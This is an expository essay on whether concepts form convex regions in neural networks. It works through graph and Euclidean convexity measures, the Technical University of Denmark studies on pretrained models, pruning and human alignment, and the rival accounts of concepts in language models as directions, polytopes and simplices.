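Even in a very small network, a class can be convex at one layer and not at another. A network that computes exclusive-or, for example, takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 if they differ. The class SAME contains (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the class DIFFERENT contains (0, 1) and (1, 0). Both pairs have the same midpoint, (½, ½). If both classes were convex, the midpoint would belong to both, but a classifier puts each point in only one class. So at least one class is not convex in the input space.

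A network can solve the problem with two hidden units,

h₁ = relu(x + y) and h₂ = relu(x + y − 1)

where relu replaces any negative number with 0.

| Input (x, y) | Class | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − 2h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | same | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | different | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | different | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | same | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A readout that outputs "different" whenever h₁ − 2h₂ exceeds ½ classifies all four cases correctly. Its boundary is a straight line in the plane of h₁ and h₂, so both classes are convex there. According to *Breaking Through*, a textbook chapter on multi-layer networks, the basic principle of deep learning is that hidden layers provide new coordinates in which classes that were not linearly separable before can be separated by a straight line.

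The Euclidean score is higher in the hidden layer than in the input space. In the input space, this network outputs "same" only where x + y is at most ½ or at least 1½. Of ten evenly spaced points between (0, 0) and (1, 1), two at each end meet that condition, so the pair scores 0.4. In the hidden layer, the same two inputs become (0, 0) and (2, 1). The value of h₁ − 2h₂ is 0 everywhere on the line between them, so the pair scores 1.

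Whether a concept such as SAME is convex depends on the space. This was also true of grue, but a philosopher had to invent the unusual space in which grue is convex, whereas training a network routinely produces new spaces. Every class that a linear readout picks out is convex in the last of these spaces, so convexity is more informative when it appears well before the readout, or in a network that nobody trained on that concept.

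Exclusive-or also shows how Euclidean and geodesic convexity can differ. Both hidden units depend only on x + y, so inputs between 0 and 1 produce only points on a bent line that runs from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then up to (2, 1). No input produces (1, ½), the midpoint of the straight line between the two members of SAME, (0, 0) and (2, 1). The path between them along the bent line passes through (1, 0), which is in DIFFERENT. SAME is therefore convex in the Euclidean sense but not in the geodesic sense. For the same reason, a class can have a Euclidean score of 100 per cent at the last layer and a much lower graph score.

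A class can also have a high graph score without being convex in the Euclidean sense. If its points form a horseshoe far from every other class, all their nearest neighbours belong to the same class. As long as the links join the horseshoe into one piece, its graph score is 1, even though a straight line between its tips leaves the horseshoe. On a poster about their work, Tětková and colleagues remark that graph convexity "resembles connectivity". A high graph score is therefore weaker support for Gärdenfors's thesis than the name "graph convexity" suggests, because a class can be connected without being convex in the sense he meant.

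### Changing the coordinates

When activation vectors feed directly into weighted sums, the next layer's weights can cancel a rotation, stretch or shift of all the points. Such a change is an invertible affine map, f(x) = Ax + b, where A is an invertible matrix and b is a fixed vector.

Euclidean convexity survives every map of this kind, because

f(tx + (1 − t)y) = t·f(x) + (1 − t)·f(y)

The ten test points on a line become ten evenly spaced points on the new line. The adjusted network classifies them as before, so the Euclidean score does not change.

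Graph convexity is less robust. Rotations, reflections and shifts don't change it, because they preserve all distances. Neither does uniform scaling, which multiplies every distance by the same number and so preserves the order of neighbours and the choice of paths. Stretching or squeezing a single axis can change both. For example, suppose two cats are at (0, 0, 0) and (4, 0, 0), a third cat is at (2, 1, 0), a dog is at (2, 0, 2), and each point is linked to its two nearest neighbours. The path between the first two cats is 4.47 long through the third cat and 5.66 long through the dog, so the pair scores 1. Dividing the third coordinate by 4 and multiplying the weights that act on it by 4 leaves the outputs unchanged but moves the dog to (2, 0, ½). The path through the dog is then only 4.12 long, so the pair scores 0.

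Affine maps can change the graph scores of real models. In *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2024) applied affine maps to the last layers of six pretrained image models to match human judgements of similarity. The scores changed by between −1.3 and +5.7 percentage points. These changes are modest, but the maps were not chosen to change the scores.

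Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a measured quantity is a property of the parameters, not the model, if changing the parameters can alter it while leaving the network's function intact. How far this counts against the graph score depends on where the score is measured. A transformer computes how much one word should draw on another by multiplying a "query" vector from the first with a "key" vector from the second. If each is a single number, a query of 2 and a key of 3 give 6, and so do 20 and 0.3. The distances between queries are therefore arbitrary. Yao and colleagues note that the same change has no effect on the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to. Many transformers also rescale this vector by its length before using it, so the weights cannot in general cancel an uneven stretch of it. A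 graph score taken from the residual stream is less arbitrary than one taken from queries or keys.

At the readout, representations can vary more without changing the model's predictions. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends an earlier proof about language models that assign the same probabilities to every next word. If two such models have the same number of dimensions and their vectors span all of them, their final representations differ only by an invertible linear map. Any class that is Euclidean convex in one is also convex in the other, but distances can differ a great deal. If the vectors do not span all the dimensions, the readout ignores some directions, and the models can differ there in ways that no linear map captures.

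### What a fair test has to settle

Researchers can label each point with the class the network assigns or the class people assigned. Tětková and colleagues used people's labels in earlier work but switched to the model's labels in 2023 because these show more directly how the model makes its decisions. Their pretrained image model had no classes of its own, so they trained a linear probe on its last layer. The probe classified only 46.8 per cent of test images correctly, compared with 83.6 per cent after fine-tuning. In the pretrained model, a convex region for the model's label "beagle" might therefore contain mostly other dogs. Gärdenfors's thesis is about concepts that people have, so people's labels test it more directly. The softmax theorem also does not guarantee convexity for those labels unless the network classifies everything correctly.

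The choice of layer matters because, if researchers use the labels the model assigns, Euclidean convexity scores must reach 100 per cent by the last layer. In the space of raw pixels, convexity can fail badly. An illustration in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* shows a straight line between two images of one class crossing the regions of four other classes, while a bent path between the same images stays inside their own class's region.

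A score also needs a baseline. Tětková and colleagues assigned labels at random and recalculated the graph scores, with these results for the pretrained models:

| Data | Classes | One over the number of classes | Graph score with random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.13% |
| Newsgroup posts | 20 | 5% | 5.13% |
| Spoken digits | 10 | 10% | 9.15% |
| Blood cells | 8 | 12.5% | 12.74% |
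| Wrist-sensor recordings | 4 | 25% | 25.05% |

With C classes of similar size, a node on a path has a chance of about 1/C of carrying the right label. The version of the study published in a journal, *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2025), gives a formula that corrects for this when comparing different numbers of classes:

normalized score = (score − 1/C) / (1 − 1/C)

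A raw score of 60 per cent becomes 47 per cent with four classes but stays at 60 per cent with a thousand.

Even an unnatural concept can easily beat this baseline, however. Suppose someone merges two unrelated classes into CAT OR TRUCK, whose points form two equal clumps with no path between them. Pairs within a clump score about 1 and pairs across the clumps score 0, so the merged class scores about 50 per cent, hundreds of times the baseline for a thousand classes. A score above the baseline shows only that a class is not scattered at random. To find out whether natural concepts are unusually convex, researchers would have to compare them with unnatural ones such as CAT OR TRUCK.

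Random labels do not provide a baseline for the Euclidean score, because the network itself classifies the interpolated points. An untrained copy of the network would be a better comparison. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) replaced first-layer activations in language models with points on the straight line between two real activations. In trained models, the output typically changed little near either end of the line and abruptly in between, while in untrained models it changed at an almost steady rate.

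Sample size and the number of neighbours affect the graph score. With too few points, even the nearest neighbours are far apart, and a path can cross another class's region without passing through any of its points. With too few links, the graph splits into disconnected pieces, and pairs in different pieces score 0. With too many, most pairs are linked directly and automatically score 1. Tětková and colleagues tried 3, 5, 10 and 20 neighbours on 5,000 photographs from 100 classes and found negligible differences. When they instead linked all points within a fixed distance, the graph split up and the scores dropped towards zero. Leaving out the unconnected pairs brought the scores close to those from the nearest-neighbour graphs.

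Small samples are also a problem when testing whether flat boundaries can separate people's categories. In a space of 768 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate 769 points into any two groups, unless the points happen to line up in some special way, so separating fewer points than that gives no evidence about the categories.

In high-dimensional spaces, a few points, called hubs, are often among the nearest neighbours of many others. Shortest paths tend to run through hubs, so a single hub that the network classifies as a dog could lower the convexity scores of many other classes. Tětková and colleagues checked for hubs with two standard measures, found only mild cases in most of their data, and did not correct for them.

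The points interpolated for the Euclidean score may not resemble any real activation. For example, the midpoint of two perpendicular activation vectors of equal length is only 0.71 times as long as either vector. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes a check that would detect this shortening. It compares altered activations with the originals in direction and length, and tests whether the differences are within the natural range. In the language model Gemma 3, the altered vectors were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long as the originals, while the length ratio between natural activations mostly ranged from 0.90 to 1.11.

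A network may still treat a point sensibly even if no real input could produce it. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) tested points between the vectors that represent "apples" and "bananas" at the input of the language model Llama 3. These points match no word or part of a word in the model's vocabulary, so no text could produce them, but the model treated every one of them as a fruit. FRUIT is therefore convex in the model's input space, at least between these two members.

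## How convex class regions are in trained networks, and whether they match human judgements

Tětková and colleagues measured both convexity scores in five networks, each built for a different kind of data. All five had learned from unlabelled data. The researchers trained a linear probe on the last layer of each network and separately fine-tuned the network. Their 2023 preprint gives these accuracies:

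| Data | Network | Classes | With a probe | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | data2vec | 1,000 kinds of object | 46.8% | 83.6% |
| Wrist-sensor recordings | a 21-layer convolutional network | 4 levels of activity | 72.2% | 77.0% |
| Spoken digits | wav2vec 2.0 | 10 digits | 64% | 99.9% |
| Newsgroup posts | RoBERTa | 20 topics | 60% | 68.9% |
| Blood cells | I-JEPA | 8 cell types | 85.3% | 93.5% |

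The networks differed in how close their pretraining was to the later task. RoBERTa was pretrained on 160 gigabytes of general English text, whereas the blood-cell network was pretrained only on unlabelled pictures from the same collection of 17,092 that supplied its test images. The wrist-sensor network was pretrained on 700,000 person-days of movement data. Its labelled data came from 152 people who also wore a camera for a day so that annotators could see what they were doing.

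### Scores by layer

In all five networks, the graph scores were well above those for random labels, both before and after fine-tuning. For blood cells, the score rose quickly in the early layers and levelled off at 78.4 per cent in the pretrained network and 98.9 per cent in the fine-tuned one, compared with about 13 per cent for random labels. After correcting for the number of classes, the pretrained and fine-tuned scores are 75 and 99 per cent.

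For the wrist-sensor recordings, the Euclidean score was about 80 per cent at the first layer measured and rose to 100 per cent at the last, as softmax guarantees. The fine-tuned network had a higher score at the first layer. A change in the later layers alone can raise that score, so the increase does not show that fine-tuning rearranged the first layer's activations.

The graph scores for these recordings were lower and stayed below 100 per cent even at the last layer. Tětková and colleagues suspect that each level of activity forms several separate clusters. Light activity, for instance, might include washing up and strolling, which move the wrist in different ways.

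The two scores differed most clearly for newsgroup posts. In the pretrained network, the graph score hardly changed from layer to layer, while the Euclidean score rose sharply in the second half of the layers. Some topics, such as PC and Mac hardware, are closely related, so a shortest path between two posts on one topic can pass through posts on the other. Across the classes of all five datasets, the two scores had a correlation of 0.57.

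Fine-tuning generally raised both scores, as expected, since it trains a network to separate the same classes whose convexity the researchers then measure. The scores before fine-tuning are more informative because no labels had shaped the network. Even so, random labels are a weak baseline, since even the class CAT OR TRUCK would score higher.

An experiment in the supplement to the 2025 article comes closer to comparing natural groupings with less natural ones. Tětková and colleagues took 5,000 photographs from 100 classes and grouped their last-layer activation vectors in 24 ways, using standard clustering programs without the labels. Groupings that agreed better with the human labels tended to have higher graph scores, with a correlation of 0.91 on one measure of agreement and 0.63 on another. But clustering programs put nearby points together, so none of the 24 groupings would have contained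 anything as contrived as CAT OR TRUCK. The experiment therefore links convexity to quality only among sensible groupings, and doesn't show how natural concepts compare with arbitrary ones.

### Does convexity predict accuracy?

In a news item from the Technical University of Denmark, Jensen (2025) reports the study's main result, that the more convex a model's regions are after pretraining, the better it will learn a specialist task in fine-tuning. Tětková and colleagues tested this by comparing classes. For each class, they measured convexity in the pretrained network and recall after fine-tuning, which is the share of the class's examples that the fine-tuned network labels correctly.

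In the preprint, recall correlates with graph convexity at 0.22 and with Euclidean convexity at 0.24, each with a margin of error of 0.06. Squaring these correlations shows that a straight-line fit on either measure explains about 5 or 6 per cent of the variance in recall. The narrow margins are consistent with a calculation over all 1,042 classes. Of these, 1,000 are classes of photographs, so the result mostly describes one image model.

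The supplement fits a separate line for each kind of data, using graph convexity at the last layer of the pretrained network:

| Data | Classes | Variance in recall explained | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1,000 | 7% | below 0.001 |
| Wrist-sensor recordings | 4 | 69% | 0.17 |
| Newsgroup posts | 20 | 12% | 0.13 |
| Speech | about 35 | 1% | 0.61 |
| Blood cells | 8 | 18% | 0.29 |

The p-values in this table come from applying the standard test for the slope of a line to the supplement's figures. The p-values printed in the supplement are cumulative probabilities, which have to be subtracted from 1. For all the data combined, the supplement prints 0.952, which would normally mean no evidence of a relationship, yet the text calls the result significant. Subtracting from 1 gives 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. For photographs, the printed 0.882 becomes 0.118.

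The supplement's test is also a poor choice because it compares the scatter of the recalls around the fitted line with their scatter around a constant, as if the two came from separate samples. This makes it far too conservative when there are many classes. The standard test leaves no real doubt that convexity and recall are related for photographs, although the relationship is weak.

For the other kinds of data, the relationship could easily be due to chance. The 69 per cent for wrist-sensor recordings comes from a line fitted to only four points, and unrelated numbers would fit that well about one time in six. The speech figure seems to be based on about 35 classes, whereas the preprint used ten digits, so the data may have changed between versions.

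Pooling all the data, with only 50 of the image classes, raises the variance explained to 27 per cent, more than for any single kind of data except the wrist-sensor recordings. Part of this may reflect differences between the datasets, because the graph score depends on the number of classes and some tasks are harder than others.

For photographs, the correlation between a class's convexity after pretraining and its recall after fine-tuning is about 0.27. If both quantities roughly follow a bell curve, the more convex of two randomly chosen classes will also have the higher recall about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Convexity correlates more strongly with accuracy than do three estimates of a class's intrinsic dimension (the number of coordinates needed to describe its points in the network), none of which has a correlation above 0.09.

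A correlation of this size supports a modest claim about classes, but it does not show that convexity causes better learning. Visually distinctive classes may be both more convex and easier to learn. Photographs of zebras, for example, resemble one another and little else, so ZEBRA should form a compact region in almost any network and should also be easy to learn. One could test this explanation by checking whether convexity still predicts a class's final recall after controlling for how well the linear probe recognized the class before fine-tuning.

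Comparing the classes within one model also cannot establish that a model with more convex regions will learn better than a rival model, though the headline could suggest it. The comparison is not a direct test of Gärdenfors's idea that convexity helps people learn from a few examples, although the preprint presents it as one. The networks learned from full training sets, with about 2,400 recordings of each spoken digit. A direct test would train the network on five or ten examples of each class and measure whether it learned the more convex classes faster.

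### Choosing which layers to remove

Dorszewski, Tětková and Hansen (2024), in *Convexity Based Pruning of Speech Representation Models*, used the graph score to prune speech networks, which means removing parts of them to make them smaller and faster. They took seven pretrained networks with 12 or 24 transformer layers and had them recognize which of 35 words someone is saying and, as a separate task, which of 388 people is speaking.

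Before fine-tuning, they measured the convexity of words and speakers at every layer, using the true labels. They then deleted all the layers after the one where the relevant score peaked or stopped rising noticeably, and fine-tuned what was left. Averaged over the networks, the results were:

| | Words | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Layers kept in 12-layer networks | 8 | 2 |
| Layers kept in 24-layer networks | 15 | 4 |
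| Parameters removed | 22% or 32% | 67% or 76% |
| Change in training time | −23% | −48% |
| Change in time per recording | −26% | −59% |
| Relative change in accuracy | −0.25% | +1.2% |

The average gain in speaker recognition excludes the large version of HuBERT, which reached only 69.6 per cent at full size but 96.4 per cent after pruning. Including it would have made the average much larger.

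To check the choice of layer, Dorszewski and colleagues also cut the 12-layer networks after every second layer and trained each version to recognize words. Keeping eight layers was best for three of the four networks, and keeping ten was slightly better for the fourth. But accuracy varied little with the number of layers kept. The networks still got 96 to 98 per cent of the words right with four or six layers, and more than 92 per cent with two.

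The rule also requires some judgement. In three of these networks the score for words was highest at layer 10, but the researchers chose layer 8 because the score rose little after that. A rule of thumb such as "keep the first two thirds" would have led to the same choice. The score did provide useful guidance for speakers, where it led the researchers to keep only two of the twelve layers, far fewer than the rule of thumb would suggest.

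Measures other than convexity can also guide pruning. In *How Redundant Is the Transformer Stack in Speech Representation Models?*, Dorszewski, Jacobsen and colleagues (2024) compared the layers of speech networks using three measures of representational similarity. They could remove up to 40 per cent of the transformer layers without further training and keep over 95 per cent of the predictive capacity. Speech networks seem to have many redundant layers, which limits what successful pruning can show about convexity.

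The pruning study's most telling result for Gärdenfors's thesis is that, in the full networks, the convexity of a class depended on the fine-tuning task. Fine-tuning on words brought the convexity of words close to 100 per cent in the later layers and sharply reduced the convexity of speakers. Fine-tuning on speakers had the opposite effect. Phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, became more convex after fine-tuning on words and less convex after fine-tuning on speakers.

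Pretraining had a similar influence. In most of the pretrained networks, words became more convex from layer to layer. In wav2vec 2.0, their convexity rose only up to layer 8, then fell back to the level of the early layers. This network had learned to predict units close to the raw sound, while the others had learned to predict more abstract ones. Convexity in a network therefore depends heavily on its training objective. People may still have convex concepts for their own reasons, but a convex region in a network is not in itself evidence that the concept is natural.

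### The odd one out

Researchers have used an odd-one-out task to test whether networks group things as people do. Participants see pictures of three objects and choose the one that differs most from the other two. The pictures come from THINGS, a collection covering 1,854 kinds of object that people can easily name, including animals, foods and tools. The choice is obvious for a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but people disagree about a knife, a table and a candelabra.

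One can run the same test on a network by comparing its activation vectors for the three pictures. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Suppose the similarity is 0.8 for cat and dog, 0.3 for cat and candelabra, and 0.2 for dog and candelabra. The cat and the dog are the most similar pair, so the candelabra is the network's odd one out.

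The network's score is the share of human choices it matches. Guessing gives 33.3 per cent. Even a perfect predictor could not reach 100 per cent, because people do not always agree. Researchers estimated the highest achievable score at 67.2 per cent, using 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets.

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, applied this test to a wide range of image networks. A network's accuracy at classifying photographs was almost uncorrelated with its agreement with people (the correlation was 0.099). Making networks larger did not consistently improve agreement, but the training data and objective affected it considerably. The networks represented food and animals much as people do, but matched people less well on dimensions such as whether an object is related to sport or royalty.

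Convexity could have turned out to be as poor a guide to human odd-one-out judgements as accuracy is. A network might group pictures of apples together and pictures of lemons together, but place the apples nearer to cars than to lemons. APPLE and LEMON would then both be convex, but the network would fail the odd-one-out test.

In *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, Dorszewski and colleagues examined how concept convexity and human-machine alignment are related in three kinds of vision transformer: ViT, BEiT and data2vec. They tested a 12-layer base version and a 24-layer large version of each, before and after fine-tuning. At each layer they computed the odd-one-out score and the graph convexity of 27 broad categories that people had sorted the THINGS objects into. Random labels would give a convexity of about 4 per cent.

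The correlation between convexity and agreement with human judgements was 0.91 in the first half of the layers. In the second half, it was 0.40 for the pretrained networks and −0.54 for the fine-tuned ones. It dropped because agreement peaked in the middle layers of every kind of network and then fell, while convexity in the fine-tuned networks kept rising through the last layer.

The correlation of 0.91 is less impressive than it looks, because its data points are layers and both quantities increase with depth in the first half of a network. Any two things that increase together will correlate strongly, as height and vocabulary do among schoolchildren. The correlation shows that broad human categories and human-like similarities form in the same part of the network, but not whether either depends on the other.

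Dorszewski and colleagues fitted an affine map to each layer's activations to make the network's choices match people's better, then measured how graph convexity changed. At the last layer of the pretrained networks, the map raised agreement by 13.7 percentage points on average and convexity by 3.1. At the middle layer, agreement rose by 9.7 points and convexity by only 0.4. At the last layer of the fine-tuned networks, agreement rose by 14 points while convexity fell by 2.5.

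Closer agreement with human judgements slightly increased convexity in some places and slightly reduced it in others. The increase applies only to the graph score, because invertible affine maps leave Euclidean convexity unchanged.

Fine-tuning was the other intervention. It raised the convexity of the 27 categories in all six networks, by 26.9 points on average, but its effect on agreement varied:

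| Network | Convexity before | Convexity after | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT base | 56.5% | 72.5% | 34.7% | 41.3% |
| ViT large | 58.7% | 68.3% | 34.5% | 44.6% |
| BEiT base | 20.5% | 64.8% | 37.0% | 38.4% |
| BEiT large | 20.2% | 71.7% | 37.0% | 36.3% |
| data2vec base | 40.2% | 66.3% | 41.2% | 33.7% |
| data2vec large | 57.7% | 71.8% | 41.8% | 35.3% |

Making human categories more convex in a network is evidently not enough to make its similarity judgements match those of people. BEiT large is the clearest case. Its categories went from 20 to 72 per cent convex, but its judgements matched human ones slightly less often than before. The categories of the two data2vec networks also became more convex, yet these networks lost most of their agreement with human judgements and ended near chance.

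The table also gives some support to the convexity thesis, because the 27 broad categories became more convex after fine-tuning even though the networks weren't trained on them. The softmax guarantee covers only the specific kinds of object that fine-tuning taught the networks to recognize. Fine-tuning probably drew related kinds together, for example by placing all the breeds of dog near one another. That would be enough to make ANIMAL more convex, but a network could still wrongly place dogs closer to sofas than to horses.

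Across the layers of each pretrained BEiT and data2vec network, convexity and agreement with human judgements correlated at 0.95 or more. These networks had learned by filling in hidden parts of pictures. For ViT, which had learned from labels from the start, the correlation was between 0.6 and 0.7. With only three kinds of network, it is hard to tell whether the training objective explains the difference.

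### Colours, tones and tastes in language models

Every published use of the graph score on trained networks seems to involve the same group at the Technical University of Denmark, so the measurements have apparently not been repeated independently. The largest networks the group tested have 24 layers and roughly 300 million parameters, and its only text model was the small RoBERTa. Nobody seems to have applied the score to a language model the size of a modern chatbot. Research on larger language models has instead compared the models' similarities between concepts with people's.

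*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports one such comparison, using the odd-one-out task. It tested whether representations of the THINGS objects from the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 3, a text model, predict the choices people made when looking at pictures. The predictions remained below the ceiling set by human disagreement, and the representations diverged from human judgements on some visual dimensions.

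*Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* (Singh and Chopra, 2026) examines colour, pitch, taste and emotion, which are closer to Gärdenfors's own examples. Singh and Chopra gave four language models, with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, short phrases such as "The description of the color given as #9B081A" and recorded the activation vector for the end of each phrase at every layer. They used multidimensional scaling to make a map from the cosine distances between these vectors, as psychologists do with people's ratings, and compared it with a map based on human data.

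In three of the four models, the colour map matched the human one best at an intermediate layer and less well before and after. Where the match was best, the colours formed a ring like the human colour wheel. In the fourth model, Qwen 3, the match recovered briefly in the later layers before declining again. Musical tones formed a smooth arc from low to high, most clearly in the intermediate layers.

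Emotions lined up with two human dimensions, pleasantness and intensity, and this arrangement lasted better into the later layers. Taste matched human judgements least well. Its overall layout resembled the human one, but the distances between individual pairs of tastes fitted poorly, and the match varied erratically from layer to layer.

The colour and pitch results may partly reflect how Singh and Chopra described the stimuli. They gave colours as codes such as #9B081A, which specifies the amounts of red, green and blue (here 155, 8 and 26 on a scale from 0 to 255), and tones as frequencies, such as 261.63 Hz. A model that interprets these numbers correctly could arrange colours and tones in a sensible order without having learned from ordinary language how they look or sound. This explanation does not apply to the emotions and tastes, which were given as ordinary words or the names of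 substances.

*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, October 2026) used people's own descriptions of colours, from "dark green" to "garden's darkest night", and found a much weaker match. The study tested six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, one of which had also been trained on images. For each layer, it compared the similarities between descriptions with the similarities between the actual colours in CIELAB, scoring the match from 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect).

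In samples of 122 English descriptions, the best layer of each text-only model scored between 0.20 and 0.26. The best layer was usually the first, and scores fell to between 0.08 and 0.17 by the last layer. Peak scores were three to four times higher for descriptions that contained a basic colour word such as "red" than for descriptions without one. The models seem to capture perceived similarity mainly where the wording makes it explicit.

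The two studies used different models, stimuli and measures, so their scores are not comparable. Both found that the match with human colour space fades towards the output, where a language model chooses its next word. The image networks also matched human judgements best before their last layers. A search for human-like concepts in a network should therefore include earlier layers, especially since softmax makes Euclidean convexity uninformative in the last one.

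Neither study measured convexity, and a poor match with human distances does not rule it out. Loyola and colleagues also trained linear probes to tell warm colours from cool ones, and a probe on layer 6 of Mistral 7B was right 96.7 per cent of the time. A linear probe divides the space with a flat boundary, so nearly all the warm descriptions lie on one side and nearly all the cool ones on the other. A language model can thus have separate convex regions for WARM and COOL even if the distances between shades within each region bear little relation to how people see them.

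## Regions, directions and polytopes as rival accounts of concepts in models

Convexity scores treat a concept as a region, but many language model researchers describe concepts as directions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept such as FEMALE corresponds to a fixed direction in a model's representation space. Moving an activation vector in that direction makes the model more likely to write "queen" rather than "king", and the vector's component along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present.

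The directions account is attractive partly because it lets a model represent many more concepts than it has dimensions. A 2,000-dimensional space has only 2,000 exactly perpendicular directions, but it has vastly more that are nearly perpendicular and so hardly interfere with each other. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) confirms that, under this account, a set of neurons can store exponentially many features.

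### Half-spaces, polytopes and archetypes

A direction d becomes a region when we add a threshold t. The points x for which d·x is at least t form a half-space, which is convex but unbounded. If d is (1, 0) and t is 2, the region contains both (3, 0) and (3000, 0), and the second point may be unlike any representation the model produces.

Several such conditions together define an intersection of half-spaces, which is also convex. The conditions x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0 leave an unbounded quarter of the plane, and adding x + y ≤ 4 reduces it to a triangle. A bounded region with flat sides, like this triangle, is a polytope.

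One can also build a polytope from its corners. An archetype is an extreme example of something. The convex hull of a set of archetypes consists of all their weighted averages, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. The archetypes (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4) give the same triangle as before, and weights of ½, ¼ and ¼ give the point (1, 1) inside it.

All these shapes are convex, so finding that a concept is convex does not decide between them, but moving an activation far in the concept's direction could. If the concept is a half-space, an activation that has crossed the boundary stays a member however much further it moves. If the concept is the convex hull of some archetypes, the activation should come closest to an archetype at some point and then leave the region. Typical members also sit in different places under these accounts. The strongest instance of a direction is the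 furthest one out, whereas archetypes sit at the corners and a prototype usually sits near the middle.

### From "is an animal" to a vector

A language model scores each possible next word y by the product l·g(y), where l is the activation vector for the text so far and g(y) is a fixed vector for the word. For a concept with a natural opposite, such as female (versus male), the step from "king" to "queen" gives a direction. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) worked out what a vector would have to look like for a concept without a natural opposite, such as "is an animal", in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*.

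Suppose the text so far is "I have a" and we add a multiple α of the ANIMAL vector v to l. This adds α·v·g(y) to the score of each word y. Animal words should become more likely as a group, but the relative probabilities of "dog" and "tiger" should not change, nor should those of "flower" and "car". Two words keep the same relative probability only if v·g(y) is the same for both, so this product must have one value for all animal words and another for all other words.

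A suitable choice of origin makes the value for non-animals zero. The animal words then all lie on a flat surface at some distance b from the origin, and Park and colleagues give the vector v the length b, so that it just reaches that surface. Convexity follows because if every animal word has the same product with v, so does every average of animal words. One still has to test whether a model contains such a vector.

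The same reasoning gives a geometry for hierarchies. Replacing a bird's name with a mammal's should not affect whether the word names an animal, so the step from BIRD to MAMMAL must be perpendicular to ANIMAL. The step from ANIMAL to MAMMAL must also be perpendicular to ANIMAL. For example, if ANIMAL is at (4, 0, 0), MAMMAL could be at (4, 3, 0) and BIRD at (4, 0, 3).

Park and colleagues represent a set of categories, such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile, by the convex hull of their vectors. They prove that this hull is a simplex (a triangle for three categories, a tetrahedron for four) if the model can give the categories any combination of probabilities. The reason is easier to see if each category is treated as a single word. If the vector for "fish" lay midway between those for "mammal" and "bird", its score would always be the average of theirs, and the model could never make "fish"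 the most likely word. If the four vectors lay at the corners of a square, the two pairs of opposite corners would always have the same total score, so the model could not raise one word's score without changing any of the others.

To test the theory, Park and colleagues estimated vectors for 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy from general to specific. They used Google's Gemma model and later added LLaMA-3. The vectors from parent to child concepts were nearly perpendicular to those from grandparent to parent, and the animal categories formed a tetrahedron.

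### Bleggs and rubes

Similar results appear where there is no hierarchy to find. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, ran the same code on made-up categories. One category contains "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine", according to *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier post about the experiment. These categories also produced right angles and simplices, and so did real animal categories when random vectors replaced the trained word vectors.

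The simplices are unsurprising, because any four points form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane, and four points in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions almost never do. Other vectors will hardly ever fall inside the tetrahedron, because it spans only three dimensions.

The right angles come partly from how Park and colleagues prepare the data. Before measuring angles, they shift and stretch the word vectors so that these vary equally in every direction, a procedure called whitening. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* illustrates the effect with a language of six words, a to f, in six dimensions. Whitening can make all six vectors perpendicular, so we can put each word one unit along its own axis. Now call a, b and c "bleggs", call the others "rubes", and call a on its own a "lant". The BLEGG vector is the average of its three words, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0), and the step from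 BLEGG to LANT is (⅔, −⅓, −⅓, 0, 0, 0). Their product is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0, so the step is perpendicular to BLEGG, although the categories mean nothing. (Golechha and colleagues use the sum of the three words instead of the average. The product is then −2, but the average is what Park's scaling requires.)

A real model has far more words than dimensions, so whitening cannot make all the word vectors perpendicular. But two random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine typically about 0.02 above or below zero. In simulations in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024), a model with enough dimensions also tended to learn nearly perpendicular vectors for concepts, whether or not the concepts depended on each other.

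Park agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines and said that the second version of the paper, from October 2024, added them. Park disputed one of the critics' examples, in which joy and sadness had seemed perpendicular although they are opposites. The critics had never estimated a vector for joy. When Park estimated one with their word lists, the cosine between the two emotions was 0.22, and the cosine between SADNESS and the step from JOY to SADNESS was 0.68, far from the 0 that perpendicular vectors would give.

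High dimensionality alone also does not make the step from a parent concept to its child perpendicular to the parent. If a parent is at (1, 0) and an unrelated child is at (0, 1), the step between them is (−1, 1), and its cosine with the parent is −0.71. The step is perpendicular only if the child's component along the parent equals the parent's vector. When Park paired children with random parents, the right angles disappeared.

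Overlapping word lists produce right angles, as in the blegg example, where the word for LANT is also one of the words for BLEGG. Park found the same in Gemma after shuffling the word vectors, which is like having a child category of "dog", "sandwich" and "running" and a parent that adds "France", "scientist" and "diamond". When Park then estimated parents and children from separate samples of words, only the real categories kept their right angles. This is much better evidence than the original pictures, because neither whitening nor overlap can explain the difference between the real and shuffled categories.

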